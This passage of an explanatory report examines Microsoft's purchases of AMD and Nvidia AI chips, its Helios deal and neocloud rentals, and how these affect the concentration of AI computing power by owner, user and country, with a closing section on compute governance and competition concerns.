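Epoch AI treats Omdia's estimates of customers' shares of AMD sales as high-end, because it finds it unusual for two customers to buy 80% of a product and has only one source for the figures. Omdia listed just four large customers. If Omdia missed some smaller buyers, Microsoft's share would be below 30%, but the count of 96,000 chips for Microsoft could still be right. However, the total for the four customers is close to Epoch AI's estimate of all MI300X sales, which leaves little room for other buyers unless Omdia's counts for the large ones are too high.

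Microsoft's AMD purchases may have fallen after 2024. There is little sign on Azure of the MI300X's successors, the MI325X and then the MI350 series. In November 2025, CRN's *AMD Notes ‘Sharp’ Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs* named Oracle, Crusoe, DigitalOcean, TensorWave and Vultr as cloud companies using the MI350, but not Microsoft. When the Helios agreement became public in July 2026, Techzine's *Microsoft Azure will use AMD Helios racks* described the MI300X as Azure's earlier AMD option. Microsoft could have used the newer chips internally without announcing it.

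If Microsoft did mostly skip them, Epoch AI's figures for 2025 are probably too high. Epoch AI had no new estimates for that year, so it carried the 2024 shares forward as high-end figures and allowed for a wide range of error.

### The Helios agreement

On 20 July 2026, AMD and Microsoft announced that Azure would install Helios racks "at scale". AMD (2026) says that Azure will use them for inference for Microsoft's own services and its customers, and that shipments will start in the second half of the year. Azure calls its version the ND MI455X v7.

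Capacity's *Microsoft to deploy AMD’s next-gen Helios platform in Azure AI infrastructure expansion* (2026) notes that AMD had no comparable complete data-centre system before Helios. Azure's MI300X machines linked eight GPUs closely, while Helios links 72, the same number as Nvidia's NVL72. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft will use AMD’s AI-optimized Helios racks in Azure* (2026), each MI455X has 432 GB of memory. That makes 31 TB per rack, about 50% more than a GB300 rack, but a Helios rack is twice as wide as a normal one.

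*From Silicon to Service* (Bhamare and Daly, 2026) explains that Azure connects the racks with a two-tier Ethernet network that Microsoft owns. Microsoft had used Nvidia's InfiniBand with the MI300X. It was less clear in July how Azure would link the GPUs inside each rack. Morgan thought Microsoft might start with an Ethernet-based system and later move to UALink, a standard that AMD and others created as an alternative to Nvidia's NVLink.

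AMD says Helios can produce up to 30% more tokens per dollar in inference. Neither AMD nor Microsoft has published Azure results that confirm this.

Microsoft and AMD did not disclose the size of the order. An AMD spokesman declined to tell Harris (2026) the scale or financial terms, according to *AMD Expands Microsoft Foothold With New Azure AI Deal*. Kampman (2026), in *Microsoft will deploy AMD’s Helios rack-scale AI accelerator ‘at scale’ on Azure*, also found no figure in watts or dollars. Meta and Anthropic did disclose the size of their AMD deals, which are for about six gigawatts and up to two gigawatts respectively.

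Morgan guessed that Microsoft was buying hundreds of thousands of GPUs for $5 billion to $10 billion. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate by Futurum Group, a research firm, cited in eWeek, of $5 million to $5.5 million per rack. At those prices, $5 billion to $10 billion would buy roughly 900 to 2,000 racks, or 65,000 to 144,000 GPUs. For $10 billion to cover 200,000 GPUs, a rack would have to cost $3.6 million. Microsoft may have negotiated a large discount, but a smaller order or a higher total cost seems more likely.

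### Deliveries by late 2026

AMD had Helios in full production by late July and planned to start shipping it by the end of September, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). On 3 November, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the company had shipped the MI455X in volume during the September quarter. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reported that she named Microsoft among five customers that had brought their first racks online. Su expected deployments to rise substantially by the end of the year.

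A rack that is online isn't necessarily ready for customers. In mid-November, Bhamare and Daly described the testing Microsoft does before customers can use one. Engineers start with a few early systems in a lab, where they check that the firmware, drivers and operating system work together and measure how fast the GPUs exchange data. Then they run heavy workloads for long periods across thousands of GPUs in the data centre, which reveals overheating and intermittent faults that shorter tests miss. Microsoft has to do this for Nvidia's racks as well, so using a second supplier adds another set of firmware, drivers and faults to deal with.

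Neither company has published the number of Helios racks in Azure, but AMD's accounts show that it can't have been very large by the end of September. AMD's whole data-centre business, including CPUs, had revenue of $8.5 billion that quarter. Even if Microsoft had been the only customer, it would have spent less than half the value of 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

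## What Microsoft's buying did to the concentration of AI computing power

AI computing power is concentrated if a few companies own most of the chips, a few developers use most of them, or most of them are in a few countries. Microsoft's buying affects each kind of concentration differently, because Azure rents out many of the chips Microsoft owns, rents others from competitors, and operates around the world.

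### Who owns the chips

Five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, including the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI had published no later figures.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Same, 2025 |
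|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% | 8% | 9% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12% | 8% | 9% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11% | 11% | 13% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | 5% | 7% to 8% |

The estimate of Microsoft's total depends heavily on its estimated share of Nvidia's sales. If that share was 18% in 2025, as Microsoft's capital expenditure suggested, the company would own a little over 3 million H100-equivalents, still more than Amazon. An error in Nvidia's total sales would affect the ranking less because, as Epoch AI points out, it would raise or lower the estimates for all of Nvidia's big customers together.

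Google leads because of its own chips, TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts them at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Epoch AI leaves out Microsoft's Maia chips because there are so few.

### How much of the rise Microsoft caused

Microsoft's buying mattered most in 2023 and 2024, when Nvidia could not meet demand for its chips. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2024 listed one indirect customer that accounted for about 19% of its revenue, and *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* names Microsoft as the main candidate. Data centres brought in about 78% of Nvidia's revenue that year, so this customer's share of data-centre sales would have been about 24%.

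OpenAI gained a lot from these purchases. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and OpenAI's computing power grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic had about 209,000 by then. But even Microsoft was short of chips, and in 2023 it agreed to rent servers from Oracle, a direct competitor, to run AI features in Bing, according to 杨's *消息称微软不再续签甲骨文 AI 算力租赁协议* (2026).

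The chips Microsoft bought during the two-year shortage made up roughly a quarter of its computing power at the end of 2025, and about 4% of the world's. By Omdia's counts, it bought at most about 650,000 Hoppers in those years, plus AMD chips equivalent to about 127,000 H100s. The world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

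Microsoft's buying in 2025 doesn't seem to explain the five companies' growing share either. Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue stayed at 21%, while the other four's combined share rose from 32% to about 39%. Meta and Oracle gained the most. Oracle's capital expenditure roughly tripled to $35 billion, and it said the "vast majority" of its spending went on computing equipment.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI partly assumed the result. Some of the increase it attributed to Amazon, Google and Oracle could belong to Microsoft, though Microsoft's capital expenditure suggests that the company's share fell, if anything.

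Google's TPUs, which are unrelated to Microsoft's purchases, also raise the five companies' share. Excluding TPUs, the five owned about 64% of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Microsoft still has a large effect on the level of concentration. If smaller companies had bought all of its chips, the other four hyperscalers would have owned 54% of the world's computing power. If the other four had bought them, the figure would still be 71%. Nvidia would probably have split the chips between the two groups, so the effect of Microsoft's buying is between these two cases.

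Nvidia's sales in 2026 suggest that the concentration of ownership may have stopped rising. Customers in its Hyperscale category accounted for a restated 68% of data-centre revenue in the January quarter, but only about 55% in the July quarter and 56% in the October quarter. This comparison assumes that the later figures use the restated definition. The category also includes some companies outside the five, and Nvidia's sales don't show how many TPUs Google has added.

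### Who uses the chips

A chip in Azure counts as Microsoft's in ownership figures even if OpenAI uses it around the clock. Epoch AI therefore separately estimates the computing power that five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
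| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The last column assumes that chips start work one quarter after they are sold, which means that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running. With a two-quarter delay, about 12 million would have been running and OpenAI's share would have been about 15%. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% and thinks that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's total. Use was therefore much less concentrated than ownership.

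The estimate for OpenAI probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Azure customers. These could add up to about 25%, according to Epoch AI, or some 435,000 H100-equivalents.

By a rough estimate, OpenAI used at most a little over half of the AI chips Microsoft had running. Oracle's Abilene site supplied about 250,000 of OpenAI's H100-equivalents, which leaves at most 1.5 million from Microsoft and OpenAI's other suppliers. If a fifth of Microsoft's chips were still waiting for installation, it had about 2.8 million running. OpenAI also rented from CoreWeave, so its share of Microsoft's chips was probably much lower than this limit.

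OpenAI has become less dependent on Azure since then. In October 2025 it promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. OpenAI had already signed with Google that year, and it added Amazon in February 2026.

Azure has also gained OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, as a customer. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure and could contract up to a gigawatt of capacity. Microsoft agreed at the same time to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic's spending commitment has since grown to at least $44.9 billion. A gigawatt of Blackwell Ultras would provide about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as Anthropic used from all its suppliers at the end of 2025.

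By renting to both companies, Microsoft could make use more concentrated even if its own share of the world's chips stays the same. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their use each year, while the world total triples. Their combined share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t

which is about 41% after two and a half years. This isn't a forecast, and the two companies would need enormous revenue to pay for such growth.

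### Neoclouds and Microsoft's retreat in 2026

Nvidia has good reason to want more customers because its largest ones also design chips that compete with its own. It has invested in neoclouds, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale. In September 2025, it also agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave could not rent to anyone else, in an order initially worth $6.3 billion. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud. At the end of 2025, it had about 520,000 GPUs, equivalent to 852,000 H100s, or about 4% of the world's AI computing power.

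However, hyperscalers rent much of this capacity. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's prospectus. 杨 reported that Microsoft has committed more than $80 billion to renting from outside clouds. Contracts with Nscale account for $24 billion of that, according to Wheatley's *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026). These rented chips are in addition to the 3.5 million H100-equivalents that Microsoft owns.

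Microsoft began to pull back in the autumn of 2026. In October it ended its agreement to rent a planned Nscale site in Loughton, England, where Nscale had intended to install 23,040 Nvidia GPUs by early 2027. Grid officials had told Nscale they could not supply enough power until the 2030s. Wheatley reported that Nscale's other projects for Microsoft, in Texas, Portugal and Norway, were believed to be on track.

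Other neoclouds were late too. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because of their delays, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). IREN, which supplies Microsoft, pushed its target of more than $4 billion in annualised revenue back into 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

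In early November, news emerged that Microsoft had declined an option to rent about 700 more megawatts from Nscale in Texas. That is enough to power about 310,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, not counting cooling. The option would have more than doubled the existing agreement and could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026).

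Microsoft has also stopped renewing its 2023 rental from Oracle. Oracle's older Nvidia chips no longer met Microsoft's specifications, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). Oracle replied that demand for older chips was strong, and it had said in September that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20% above the original price. With the neoclouds, cost and delays seem to be the larger problem. 杨 reported that some Microsoft managers were unhappy with both and that the company was debating whether to sign more neocloud contracts.

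The Oracle decision hardly affects ownership, because Oracle keeps the chips and is itself one of the five hyperscalers. Loughton also makes little difference, since the site had no power to run its GPUs. The Texas option could matter more. If Nscale finds another tenant, it can still buy the chips, and the hyperscalers' share of ownership won't rise. If it doesn't, it may struggle to borrow enough to buy them, because neoclouds usually borrow against signed contracts. Nvidia would then sell the chips to someone else, quite possibly Microsoft for its own buildings. Microsoft would then own more of the world's computing power while using no more than it would have rented.

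Nscale will probably find tenants if demand stays strong. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year, and Nscale signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Anthropic before filing for its stock listing in September. But renting to a tenant like Anthropic would concentrate the use of computing power, even though having a neocloud own the chips would keep ownership more dispersed.

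### Where the chips stand

A company's nationality is only a rough guide to where its chips are, since American hyperscalers build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent chips outside China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, without counting smuggled chips. It also estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Adding these would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 13%.

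Microsoft has moved some Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates under US export licences. In a November 2025 statement, its president, Brad Smith, wrote that licences from the Biden administration had allowed Microsoft to build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there, the A100 being the Nvidia chip before Hopper. In September 2025, the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in the form of GB300s.

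An A100 has about a third of the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so the two amounts together are roughly 26,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 1% of Microsoft's computing power. The second group of licences would cover about 7,500 GB300 GPUs, or a little over 100 racks. These shipments barely change the world distribution of AI computing power, but they give customers in the Emirates local access to advanced chips while an American company controls the hardware. Smith wrote that Microsoft was using the chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

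### Oversight and market power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through its hardware, and that concentrated ownership makes this easier. Large data centres are hard to hide, and officials can count chips and stop particular buyers from getting them. A government that wanted to know about large training runs could get much of the information from five companies. It can also attach security conditions to an export licence, as the US did for Microsoft's shipments to the United Arab Emirates.

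Rules that covered only the five hyperscalers would miss 29% of the world's computing power. CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025 was more than twice as large as all the computing power OpenAI had used a year earlier, so a developer could do large-scale training outside the hyperscalers. Sastry and colleagues also warn that controls on computing power could threaten privacy and give too much power to whoever runs the controls.

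In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission raised concerns about cloud companies' power over their customers and rivals. The report examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies received rights to revenue or equity and some influence over the developers, and the developers had to spend much of the invested money on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that such deals could make it costly for a developer to switch clouds and could limit other developers' access to computing power. A cloud company might also learn confidential details about a developer whose products compete with its own.

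OpenAI and Anthropic have both added suppliers since that report, which suggests that large developers are less tied to one cloud than the staff feared. Anthropic even rents a whole data centre from SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer. But most of the new capacity still comes from a few very large owners, and Microsoft now has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Smaller developers have less to offer a cloud company in a shortage, and they can't easily sign the long, multibillion-dollar contracts that leading developers use to reserve chips in advance.
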